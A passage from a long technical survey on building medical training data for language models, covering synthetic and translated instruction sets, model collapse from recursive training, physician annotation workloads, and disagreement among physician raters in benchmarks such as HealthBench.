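2. Qwen scored each instruction for quality, complexity and relevance to medicine. It also looked for instructions that nobody could answer without the source text, such as "What dose did the second group receive?" Filtering left 333,000.
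3. For the less complex instructions, Qwen wrote two answers in different styles and a reward model picked one.
4. A language model checked whether the chosen answer addressed the instruction and had support in the source text. Clinicians revised the answers that failed.
5. For the most complex instructions, QwQ, a model built for long reasoning, wrote the answers.

Steps 3 and 4 produced about 300,000 pairs for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers used the long answers to build 33,000 preference pairs for DPO, with QwQ's answer preferred and an answer from their own model rejected.

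The clinicians in step 4 are the most valuable part of this design, but they only saw answers that a language model had already flagged. Yu and colleagues tested the automatic scoring separately by having clinicians score 3,000 items. The clinicians' average for quality was 8.35 and Qwen's was 8.27. The researchers took this as high agreement, but similar averages don't show that the clinicians and Qwen agreed on individual items. If clinicians gave two instructions 10 and 6, and Qwen gave them 6 and 10, both averages would be 8, but a filter based on Qwen's scores would keep the instruction the clinicians scored lower.

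Supervised fine-tuning on the resulting data raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 57.7% on MedQA and from 43.0% to 55.7% on the medical questions of C-Eval, a Chinese exam set. Yu and colleagues don't report training a model on the unfiltered instructions in their follow-up experiments, so it is hard to say how much the scoring contributed.

### Synthetic notes

A teacher model can also write the patient's record. For Asclepius, a model that answers questions about clinical notes, Kweon and colleagues (2023) had a language model turn published case reports into synthetic hospital notes, and then generated instructions and answers about those notes. Case reports are public, so the team could release the notes and the trained model without the restrictions that apply to anything made from MIMIC. When GPT-4 and medical professionals judged answers about real notes, Asclepius did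 about as well as versions trained on real notes.

This is probably the best argument for synthetic notes, though case reports are an unrepresentative sample of patients. Doctors tend to publish a case because it is unusual, so a dataset built from case reports will contain many rare diseases and few patients whose only problem is slightly raised potassium.

### Translation

Most medical instruction data is in English, and translating it is often the quickest way to get examples in another language. Zhou and colleagues translated English and Chinese examples into Korean and Japanese with GPT-4o-mini, then translated each one back and compared the two versions:

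```
CCTS = λ1 · (BLEU-1 + BLEU-2 + BLEU-3 + BLEU-4) / 4 + λ2 · BERTScore
```

CCTS is the "cycle-consistency translation score". The BLEU terms measure how many sequences of one, two, three and four words the original shares with the back-translated version. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of the two versions, and λ1 and λ2 set the weight of each part. Zhou and colleagues kept only examples that scored above 0.8.

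The check catches garbled text but can miss an error that is undone when the text is translated back into English. A translator might render "lisinopril held" in the invented hospital note with a word meaning "kept" instead of "paused", and that word might be translated back as "held". The score would then be perfect, even though a reader of the translated note would think the patient was still taking lisinopril.

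### Comparing native, translated and generated data

Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *MedInjection-FR*, compared the sources directly. Their French dataset has 571,436 examples:

- 77,247 native examples, mostly questions from French medical exams and from French Wikipedia articles.
- 417,674 examples that Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini translated from English datasets.
- 76,506 synthetic examples that GPT-4o wrote from French clinical cases and research abstracts.

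The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen-4B-Instruct, separately on seven mixtures of 33,493 multiple-choice questions each, with equal shares from each source in the mixture. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered exactly right when it could reply only with valid answer letters. The last column gives results from a separate test on free-text questions, in which the medical model MedGemma-27B scored an answer 1 if it contained the essential content of the reference answer and 0 if it did not.

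| Training data | All multiple choice | One right answer | Several right answers | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 37.3 | 56.2 | 18.4 | 0.36 |
| Native | 40.6 | 53.7 | 27.5 | 0.24 |
| Translated | 36.4 | 54.9 | 18.0 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic | 29.7 | 46.7 | 12.7 | 0.31 |
| Native and translated | 41.4 | 57.1 | 25.7 | 0.23 |
| Native and synthetic | 39.3 | 54.2 | 24.3 | 0.34 |
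| Translated and synthetic | 36.2 | 54.0 | 18.4 | 0.23 |
| All three | 41.0 | 56.0 | 26.0 | 0.25 |

Belmadani and colleagues conclude that native data works best and that translated data complements it. The first column supports this, but the next two suggest a narrower conclusion. All of the native data's advantage over the original model comes from questions with several right answers, where the model has to choose every correct option and no others. The original model did better on questions with one right answer. The native examples may have taught the model the conventions of French exams as much as medicine.

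The test also favoured the native and translated sources, because its questions came from those two collections in roughly equal numbers and none came from the synthetic one. The mixture of native and translated training data, which scored highest, was the closest match to the test. On free text, the synthetic examples did best of the three single sources, although no mixture beat the original model. All the training questions were multiple choice, which is poor preparation for writing answers, and MedGemma's assessments correlated only moderately (0.61) with a physician's on 100 answers.

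Even with those reservations, a fall from 37.3% to 29.7% is large. Questions translated by a language model caused a much smaller fall, perhaps because people had written the questions and decided the answers before the translation. For the synthetic questions, GPT-4o produced the question, the wrong options and the reference label.

### Inherited errors

Before training, Belmadani and colleagues had four language models grade the synthetic questions, and all four gave most of the multiple-choice questions the top score. The researchers didn't remove the low-scoring questions, and doing so might have helped. But because most questions got the top score, the grades are of little use for identifying which ones will make a model worse.

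Models that share a mistake can agree on a wrong answer, just as two physicians who use the same outdated potassium threshold can. In FineMedLM-o1, Qwen wrote the instructions, graded them and wrote many of the answers. Adding a model from another company helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's, and most large models learn from overlapping parts of the web. Model-generated preference labels and reference labels, including some of the reference labels in MedCalc-Bench, have the same weakness.

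Giving the teacher model a source text helps because a checker can compare the answer with the text, but this comparison doesn't catch errors in the text itself. FineMedLM-o1 drew its 420,000 texts at random from the medical part of a web collection, and an answer that accurately repeats an error from one of those pages would pass the check.

### Narrow variety

A teacher model that writes thousands of tasks from the same few seeds tends to repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of their instructions by calculating the entropy of verb-object pairs, using the 20 most common main verbs and the four most common objects of each. Entropy is higher when there are more pairs and they are more evenly spread. AlpaCare's dataset scored 5.57, and ChatDoctor's 100,000 online consultations scored 0.

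That comparison is misleading. ChatDoctor scores 0 because its examples share one instruction, while the patients' messages are in a separate input field that the measure ignores. Those messages came from real people and include vague descriptions, spelling mistakes and irrelevant worries. The verbs and objects in the count also cover only 22% of AlpaCare's instructions. AlpaCare probably does have a wider range of tasks, from summaries to exam questions, but that doesn't give it a wider range of patients. Generated patients can also follow demographic stereotypes, which counting verbs would not reveal.

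### Tidy cases

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built 1,268 synthetic patients from 5,602 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Software grouped questions about people of compatible age and sex who shared a diagnosis, and the language model Kimi 2.5 wrote up each group as one patient's record. One 58-year-old man has a perforated appendix with septic shock, a diabetic emergency eight months later, and respiratory failure eight months after that, each from a different question. Exam questions are written to have an answer, so their details usually point toward it.

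The software fixes the diagnoses and findings before Kimi writes the story, so developers can trace each reference label to an exam question. This is an advantage over notes that a model writes freely. Park and colleagues built the collection mainly as a test, but they released 800 patients for training, with 7,619 tasks that a program can score.

Ten physicians each labelled the same ten charts, five synthetic and five from MIMIC-IV, as real or synthetic. They were right in 53 of 100 judgements, about what guessing would give. They also didn't agree with one another about which charts looked synthetic (kappa was −0.05). Seven of the ten physicians labelled the same synthetic chart as real.

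The study was small, and its margin of error runs from 43% to 63%, so physicians may have a modest ability to tell the difference. A bigger limitation is that software first converted the real charts to the format of the synthetic ones. It put the sections in the same order, spelled out abbreviated laboratory panels, cut radiology reports down to their conclusions and removed the doctors' assessment and plan. Some conversion was necessary because the layout would otherwise have given the answer away, and the software left the doctors' terse wording alone. But the physicians were still judging real charts with much of the clutter removed. The result shows that the synthetic patients are plausible, but not that their charts are as hard to use as real ones.

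Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate missing data, contradictions or charting errors. A model trained only on their charts gets no practice detecting problems like the copied-forward "K 6.3" described earlier.

### Lost and invented detail

Rephrasing a real note should be the easiest kind of generation, because the note already contains all the facts. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 4.6 million MIMIC notes. Three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, rewrote each note as "high-quality" text, once as a whole and once in pieces of about 150 words.

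The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 break a sample of original and rephrased notes into single facts, more than 10,000 in all, and compare them:

```
precision = facts in the new note that the original supports / all facts in the new note
recall    = facts in the original that the new note supports / all facts in the original
```

The invented note from earlier contains five facts: potassium of 6.3, lisinopril paused, potassium of 4.6 on day 2, discharge on amlodipine, and a repeat test in a week. A model might rewrite it as "The patient's potassium was high. The doctors paused lisinopril and discharged him on amlodipine 5 mg." The original supports three of the new note's four facts but not the dose, so precision is 0.75. Only two of the original's five facts, the pause and the discharge on amlodipine, appear in full in the new note, so recall is 0.40. The new note reads better than the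 original, but a colleague relying on it would not know to repeat the test.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern throughout. The table gives their results, where long notes are those of more than 2,000 words.

| | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, notes of all lengths | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Llama, long notes | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Llama, long notes in pieces | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral, notes of all lengths | 0.97 | 0.81 |
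| Mistral, long notes | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, long notes in pieces | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Llama dropped more than two thirds of the facts in long notes. When it processed the notes in pieces, it recovered most of them but made more unsupported statements, because it often lacked the context needed to understand a passage. These figures depend on Gemini's judgement and a small sample. Larger models may do better, although Liu and colleagues got similar results with two other models.

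One of the researchers also sorted the errors by hand. The most common error was misreading clinical context. Some models mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates or confused past events with current ones. They also made up names and dates where MIMIC has only underscores. A model trained on such notes may learn to fill any gap with something plausible, although the invented names don't harm anyone's privacy.

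Whether the losses matter depends on the task. Liu and colleagues trained separate models to predict deaths in hospital, readmissions and billing groups, and these did about as well with rephrased notes as with the originals. Models that assigned diagnosis codes, choosing from about 8,000 possibilities, did 4–10% worse with notes that had been rephrased whole, a problem that testing only the prediction of deaths would have missed. Rephrasing the notes in pieces closed much of that gap.

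Rephrased notes did help when the researchers added them to the real notes instead of using them as replacements. For 391 rare codes with only ten examples each, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, nearly tripled from 0.036 to 0.104, though that is still poor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rephrased notes do not protect privacy, because each one retells a real patient's record.

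### Repeated training on generated text

Generated text is also entering the records that future datasets will draw on. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 31.5% for the share of US hospitals that already had generative AI in clinical use. If models train on records that earlier models wrote, rare findings can disappear, which is a form of model collapse.

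Chance alone can cause this. Suppose 2 of 5,000 reports mention a rare tumour. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 5,000 new reports, the next model learns from those, and so on. Each set has about as many mentions as the one before, with some random variation, but once a set has none, the next model cannot learn to mention the tumour. The chance that all mentions have disappeared is 14% after one round and 47% after four. Real models also overproduce common wording, which speeds up the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly describes the process as a random walk in which a model trained on the same amount of data each round loses information it cannot recover.

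He et al. tested what happens when models are repeatedly trained on generated clinical text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and had it write a new set. Each later round started from the original GPT-2 and trained only on the previous round's output. After four rounds, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and a sample of the reports mentioned no masses, nodules or fractures. Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, failed differently on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary tripled, but the added words were irrelevant, and terms for the types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. A developer who tracked only vocabulary size would have mistaken this for an improvement in the notes.

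Two physicians also corrected discharge summaries that models from four successive rounds had written for 25 patients. They changed 57% of the text from the first model, which had trained on real summaries, 65% from the second, and about 88% from the third and fourth. The summaries clearly got worse, although the first model was already bad enough that few hospitals would have used it.

Training only on generated text is a worst case, and He and colleagues also tried keeping some real reports in every round. They measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Before the first round, perplexity on real reports was about 5.4.

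| Share of real reports in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

Even a 25% share of real data prevented nearly all of the damage by this measure. Adding more generated text did not prevent it, and perplexity rose to 346.6 with up to 25,000 generated reports per round instead of 5,000. Outside medicine, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes two similar remedies from earlier research: keeping all the data from previous rounds, including the original real data, or keeping the generated share small.

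Low perplexity shows that a model can still predict real reports, but not that it writes varied ones. With 25% real data, the model's reports used only 43 different words. He and colleagues then added a filter that kept the generated reports most similar to real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. This raised the count to 93 words, which is still a tiny vocabulary for radiology. Mixing in real data therefore preserves a model's ability to predict real reports much better than it preserves variety in the reports it writes, at least for a model as small as GPT-2.

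There is less evidence on human checking. He and colleagues call for clinicians to approve generated text before patients receive it, and for hospitals to label it permanently in the record. Both proposals are sensible, but the researchers tested only the automatic filter. They measured how much the physicians corrected but did not train a new model on the corrected summaries.

Liu and colleagues tested a milder form of repetition, in which a model rephrased its own output five times without retraining. Readmission predictions stayed stable, while diagnosis coding got steadily worse but never collapsed. Each version was based on the previous one, which kept the text from drifting as far as in the X-ray experiment.

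Most instruction datasets are closer to this milder case, since developers usually generate them once, with a teacher stronger than the model being trained, and often from documents that people wrote. Human-written documents will get harder to find in hospital archives as AI tools draft more of the notes. The X-ray reports that He and colleagues used date from 2011 to 2016, so radiologists wrote them without help from a language model.

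## How physicians write and check the data, and how far they agree

Some physicians write training examples from scratch. Many more correct a language model's drafts or score its finished answers. In either case, the value of their medical judgement depends on how much time they have per item and whether another competent physician would reach the same verdict.

### From recruitment to adjudication

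A project usually recruits physicians by specialty and seniority and gives them written guidelines. Nazar and colleagues recommend training the reviewers and then having them score a trial batch, so the organisers can measure agreement before the real work starts. The trial also exposes vague wording in the guidelines. If the guidelines for the potassium question require only "suitable urgency", one reviewer may accept advice to call the practice this week while another insists on today.

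One physician then writes or edits each item, and another reviews it. If they disagree, the project needs a further review, called adjudication, to settle the matter.

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba describe in unusual detail how 141 physicians built 2,500 Chinese cases, each with a reference answer and 30 yes-or-no criteria. ClinConsensus is a test set, but training data of the same quality would take the same work. For the largest part of the test set, 100 fully qualified hospital doctors wrote about 1,800 cases. They trained on the guidelines, did a pilot round and reviewed cases written by colleagues in their own specialty. Another 19 physicians, all senior, checked between 10% and 30% of each author's cases, adjusting the share to the quality they found. The team dropped any case that still failed after three revisions.

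Each case took 8 to 16 hours to write, depending on its difficulty, and another 2 to 4 hours to review independently. The whole set comes to 35,000 to 40,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at about RMB 1.6 million, or RMB 40–46 (roughly US$6) an hour. The hours also look like round estimates, but either the pay was low for experienced hospital doctors or the cases took less time than the team reports.

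If each of AlpaCare's 52,000 examples had taken 10 to 20 hours, the dataset would have required at least half a million hours. Simple questions and answers take far less work than cases with 30 criteria, but the estimate shows why developers who want large datasets have a model write the examples and physicians check them.

### SafeMed-R1 and its 311,088 checked examples

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMed-R1*, report one of the largest checking efforts. SafeMed-R1 is a Chinese medical model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the researchers published it in May 2026. A language model expanded an initial set of questions into multiple-choice items, each with a reference label and a written explanation. Physicians then reviewed them in two passes:

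1. They marked each question and answer 1 or 0 for being relevant, correct and sufficient.
2. They scored the explanation for accuracy, structure, completeness, terminology and clinical usefulness. If the reference label was wrong or two options were right, they had to discard the item. They had to rewrite any other item that fell short of full marks.

The team stored the scores and edits with each item, so an auditor could later see what the physicians had changed.

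DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also attempted each question up to five times. It failed every time on 6.4% of them, and at least two licensed clinicians from a panel independently assessed each of those. This method finds suspicious labels with little effort, but it misses any mistake that DeepSeek-R1 shares with the model that wrote the question.

Ding and colleagues started with 362,130 candidates and kept 311,088. They write that at least two licensed clinicians approved every item they kept. The work took 160 physicians two months, which implies this load:

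```
311,088 items × 2 approvals / 160 physicians / 60 days ≈ 65 approvals per physician per day
```

Excluding weekends, the figure is closer to 90, and neither figure counts the rejected candidates or the panel's work. Over an eight-hour day, 65 approvals leave about seven minutes each. But these were working doctors, and one who spent two hours an evening on the task would have had less than two minutes per item. That is enough time to confirm that lisinopril, of four listed drugs, is the one most likely to raise potassium, but not to look up a guideline, work through an explanation step by step, or rewrite one. Zheng and colleagues report a minimum of two hours per review. At that rate, the same approvals would have taken each physician about four years of full-time work.

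The two approvals may also be a weaker check than they seem. Ding and colleagues describe two independent assessments only for the questions that reached the panel. For the rest, one physician may have approved the question and another the explanation, leaving each part checked only once. Nine in ten reviewers were residents, doctors still in specialist training, and 47% of reviewers were in their first or second year. The researchers report no kappa or other measure of agreement between reviewers. They accepted a batch if at least 95% of it met the standard, and a fault rate of 5% would leave about 15,000 faulty items in the final set.

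The paper's percentages don't fit its totals. Ding and colleagues write that, among the retained items, 81% needed no edits, physicians revised 16%, and the team removed 3%. But removed items can't be among those retained, and the drop from 362,130 to 311,088 is 14%, not 3%. The 3% does fit their main training set of 320,710 items, since removing 3% of it leaves 311,088. If the 3% refers to that set, an earlier step must have removed about 41,000 candidates, which the paper doesn't explain. It is also unclear whether the model trained on all 320,710 items, including the 9,622 that physicians had rejected.

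The scores have a similar problem. About 94% of explanations scored 1 for structure and for completeness. The main text treats this as a middling result on a scale from 0 to 2, and therefore as the main weakness of the data, but in the annotation guide 1 is the top mark on both scales. The guide must be right, because if 1 were a middling mark, the rule about rewriting would have applied to at least 94% of the items, yet 81% went through unedited.

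Reviewers gave full marks to well over nine explanations in ten on each of structure, completeness, terminology and usefulness. The scores may be high because the model wrote good explanations, or because tired reviewers approved everything. Planting some items with known errors and counting how many the reviewers caught would distinguish the two, but Ding and colleagues don't report such a test.

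### Three annotators who left

Three doctors who had left their annotation jobs describe such work in *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (roughly, "The doctors training large models can't keep going"), an August 2026 article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The article uses pseudonyms for all three. Their accounts can't show how common these practices are, but each describes a specific way errors can enter the data.

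Zhong Sheng spent three years labelling diagnoses, drugs, operations and outcomes in hospital records for a medical software company. A new patient's record needed 10 to 20 labels and took two or three minutes, while the record of a patient with a long history could take more than 20 minutes. The daily target started at 150 patients and rose in steps. By the end, labelling 300 a day was not enough to earn full performance pay, though 300 new patients would take at least ten hours. Zhong had three years of medical college and one year at a rural clinic, and was still planning to take the licensing exam when interviewed.

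Zhou Yan spent two months scoring an internet company's health assistant. Two people scored each conversation, discussed their differences until they agreed, and passed the result to a team leader. The procedure was sound, and Zhou liked it, but there was an unwritten rule against giving full marks easily, and the leader sent work back if it had too many. The raters therefore looked for faults in answers they thought were good. Engineers used their comments to develop the next version of the model, so some of the changes would have been responses to faults the raters had invented.

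Lin Jing, a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience, worked part-time diagnosing skin conditions from single photographs. At first, with no shared standard, some doctors used the official disease classification and others used everyday names, and reconciling their answers took hours of unpaid work. A few months later the company introduced training to unify the doctors' approach, and a manager told them not to suggest very rare diagnoses. Lin would normally have listed rare possibilities, because a photograph with no history can't exclude them. Lin guessed that rare diagnoses led to disputes and rework, and turned the job down. A rule like this raises the agreement rate but makes the labels worse.

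### Physicians' answers as a target

Even with enough time, physicians may not write the best answers for a model to imitate. Much of the evidence comes from *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a successor to HealthBench that OpenAI released in April 2026. Physicians wrote conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. The conversations covered patient care, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated the rubric for each example. The researchers also asked physicians in the matching specialty to answer every example themselves, with web access and no time limit.

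The physicians' answers scored 43.7 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4, scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 without the clinical workspace scored 48.1, so the model alone accounts for less than a third of the 15-point gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians.

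There are good reasons not to treat this as a contest between doctors and machines. OpenAI built and ran the test, and its own product scored highest. Wizwand's results page, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, lists GPT-5.4 as the grader of the physicians' answers, and a model may give higher scores to answers in its own style. The examples are also unrepresentative. Hicks and colleagues picked them from 15,079 candidates, over-represented those that recent OpenAI models did poorly on by a factor of about 3.5, and included many in which physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. This selection should have hurt OpenAI's own models most, which makes their lead more impressive, but it also means the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions.

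Rubrics also reward thoroughness. A doctor who answers a colleague in two sentences may leave out points they both know and lose credit for each. The official scoring adjusts for length, which reduces the advantage of long answers but doesn't restore the credit that short ones lose.

Two other comparisons used physicians as graders. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), a separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those that physicians had written without AI, across 3,500 reviewed responses. Outside OpenAI, Zheng and colleagues had physicians from leading hospitals answer 285 ClinConsensus cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met 34% of the criteria, about 10 of the 30. On a different sample of 250 cases, two groups of physicians judged that answers from 11 AI models met 51% and 54% of the criteria. Residents made up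 most of the pool of physicians who wrote and scored the answers, and the samples differ, but the difference in samples alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

A smaller test by Ding and colleagues had a similar result. Five doctors in their first or second year after qualifying answered 30 invented cases, each with a hidden medication danger. A panel of two senior clinicians and a pharmacist found no significant difference in correctness between the doctors and SafeMed-R1, but rated the model higher on medication safety. Nearly half of those who had checked SafeMed-R1's training data were at the same career stage as these doctors.

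Newer models have probably widened the gap. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI tests published in November, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on HealthBench Professional in each of five kinds of clinical work, from treatment planning to follow-up.

Supervised fine-tuning on physicians' answers would therefore teach a strong model to leave things out. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier result that a small model learned much more from physicians' rubrics than from expert answers. Physicians probably contribute more by correcting drafts, writing criteria and judging answers than by writing answers themselves, because noticing a missing warning is easier than remembering to include every one. They also remain hard to replace as a source of knowledge about local practice and what patients actually do. However, the quality of a dataset of physicians' judgements is limited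 by how far they agree.

### How often physicians split

The largest public record of physicians judging AI answers comes from the original HealthBench. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, typically 11 per conversation. A language model generated most of the conversations. OpenAI also had physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that many conversations share, so that researchers could compare the physicians with one another.

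In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians judged whether one answer to one conversation met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. The kappa formula given earlier therefore yields about 0.36, which is low for labels that developers might treat as the truth.

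Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation comes from, with a model of this form:

```
label = overall average + effect of the physician + effect of the criterion + remainder
```

Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance. A few doctors are stricter or more lenient, but leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so developers can't solve the problem by finding and dismissing bad raters. Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance, mainly because some criteria are easier to meet than others. They explain much less of the variation in whether physicians disagree, between 3.6% and 6.9%.

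The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the individual case. If one answer lists the emergency symptoms and another doesn't, that difference ends up in the remainder even when every physician sees it. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement. The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much is disagreement. When two physicians split on 22.5% of yes-or-no labels, their disagreement contributes half of that, about 0.11, to a total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, about a quarter of the remainder comes from real differences on which physicians agree, and the rest, which is disagreement, still accounts for more than half of all the variation in the labels.

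Almost nothing the researchers measured explains why physicians disagreed. No two of the 26 specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A model using the length and wording of the texts predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and one using a numerical summary of their meaning did no better than chance.

Part of the remainder may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. No physician graded the same case twice for HealthBench, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

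Disagreement among physicians also limits how high an automatic grader can score. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with the physicians' using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and got 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 cases in October and got 0.707. Physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, and even a perfect grader couldn't score much higher because the physicians' labels conflict.

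Physicians agreed more closely in ClinConsensus, where two separate groups graded the same 82,500 criteria and reached an average macro-F1 of 0.77. Many of its criteria name a particular drug, dose or laboratory threshold, so they may leave less to interpretation than HealthBench's shared criteria.

### Missing context and true uncertainty

The clearest clue to the disagreement comes from a different set of labels, in which physicians recorded the kind of uncertainty in each of 711 of the conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the split rates on the 8,526 cases drawn from those conversations.

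| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical knowledge is unsettled | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split, so a 28.0% chance gives odds of 0.39 and a 13.2% chance gives odds of 0.15. The first odds are about 2.55 times the second.

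The likely reason is that physicians make different assumptions about details missing from the patient's message. Suppose a patient writes only, "My potassium is 5.8, should I worry?" and the model recommends a repeat test within a week. One physician imagines a healthy 30-year-old whose sample was damaged on the way to the laboratory, and marks the urgency as appropriate. Another imagines an elderly patient with kidney failure, and marks it as dangerous. If both had the same patient in mind, they might well agree.

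True medical uncertainty is different because it is common knowledge among physicians. If trials haven't settled whether a treatment helps, both reviewers know this and can see whether the answer reflects it. They can agree on how to rate the answer even if they would make different treatment decisions themselves.

The grading criteria may also affect how often physicians disagree. Across HealthBench, they disagreed most often, on 30.0% of cases, when judging whether an answer sought the context it needed, and least often, on 19.2%, when judging whether it expressed the right amount of doubt. Judging what a model should have asked may be harder. The uncertainty labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so physicians would still disagree on many cases even if no information were missing. But missing information is one of the few causes of disagreement that a developer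 can remove, by adding the patient's age, kidney function and drug list before anyone grades the answer.

### What a vote can fix

The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask more physicians and take the majority. Its value depends on why they disagree. Suppose every case has a right label, and each physician misses it at the same rate e, independently of the others. Two physicians split when exactly one of them is wrong:

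```
2e(1 − e) = 0.225,   so   e = (1 − √0.55) / 2 ≈ 0.13
majority of three wrong = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.05
```

Each physician would be wrong on about 13% of cases, a majority vote of three on about 5%, and a majority vote of five on about 2%. Two physicians would agree on a wrong label in fewer than 2% of cases. If this were right, a few extra votes per case would remove most of the wrong labels at a modest cost.

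The same split rate can also arise if 55% of cases are so clear that nobody errs, and the other 45% are so close that each physician in effect tosses a coin. Two physicians then split on half of the close cases, which is again 22.5% of the total. A third vote always produces a majority, but that majority is as random as a single vote. If there is a right label, 22.5% of the labels are wrong whether one physician votes or thirty-one do. Voting can even make errors more common. On a case where 70% of physicians would make the same mistake, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time.

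HealthBench looks more like the second picture. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases in the group where approval was nearly unanimous, and on 38.5% in the group with the lowest approval rates. This comparison is partly circular because the approval rates and the splits come from the same labels, but a weaker pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own approval rate. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that their two groups of physicians disagreed most about answers that sounded reasonable but left the emergency threshold or the follow-up plan implicit.

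The physicians' judgments are not independent in such cases because every physician is reading the same vague sentence. If an answer includes "see a doctor soon", each reviewer has to guess what "soon" will mean to the patient. Reviewers with similar training tend to guess alike, so another opinion adds little information.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Many developers treat disagreement as error and try to recover the one correct label by clarifying guidelines, collecting extra votes and adjudicating. Ye and colleagues had physicians relabel part of MedCalc-Bench for the same reason. This approach suits that dataset well because a risk score calculated from a patient's record has a correct value.

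Other researchers argue that datasets should preserve disagreement because it is informative. Physicians differ in how much risk they accept and in what their local hospitals can offer. Reducing their verdicts to one label makes a contested answer look as settled as an obvious one and hides the labellers' influence. *The Impact of Inconsistent Human Annotations on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Making* (Sylolypavan et al., 2023) gave an early demonstration that intensive care consultants labelled patients differently and that the models trained on their labels differed too.

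The simplest way to keep the information is to train on the share of physicians who gave each verdict. For a model that estimates the probability p that an answer meets a criterion, the loss becomes

```
L = − q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)
```

where q is the share of physicians who marked the criterion as met. The loss is smallest when p equals q. If three of five physicians say "met", the model learns to answer 0.6. A majority label sets q to 1 and pushes the model towards certainty about a case on which two of the five physicians disagreed. Another method is to model each physician separately, so that a developer can see who would accept an answer and who wouldn't. Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest reporting a model's results separately for agreed and contested cases, which would distinguish a model that was wrong from one that sided with the minority.

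These methods need more raters than most projects have. In 94% of HealthBench cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, so any disagreement is one against one. This could mean that physicians are evenly divided or that one of the two made a mistake. Asking three more physicians about only the disputed cases would add about 20,000 judgements to the existing 60,896. The extra votes would distinguish most mistakes from real divisions, but would miss cases where the first two physicians made the same mistake.

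The evidence on missing context suggests adding the missing information to a case before choosing between the two views. If physicians still disagree once they know the patient's age and kidney function, and have had time to correct mistakes, their disagreement is probably real and worth recording. With the skin photographs that Lin Jing labelled, a project that doesn't record disagreement can lose correct labels. If one dermatologist in five names a rare disease, a majority vote deletes that label, and the manager's rule would have stopped the dermatologist from giving it, even though it is the only correct label for the few patients who have the disease.

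## Collecting preferences: pairs, rankings and rubrics

Pairs became the standard form of preference data because choosing the better of two answers takes less time than writing a good one. But a choice alone doesn't record the reason for it, and physicians often disagree about which answer in a pair is better. Some developers have a language model make the choices. Others pay physicians to make them, and have recently also asked physicians to help turn the reasons into rubrics.

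### Verdicts from a language model

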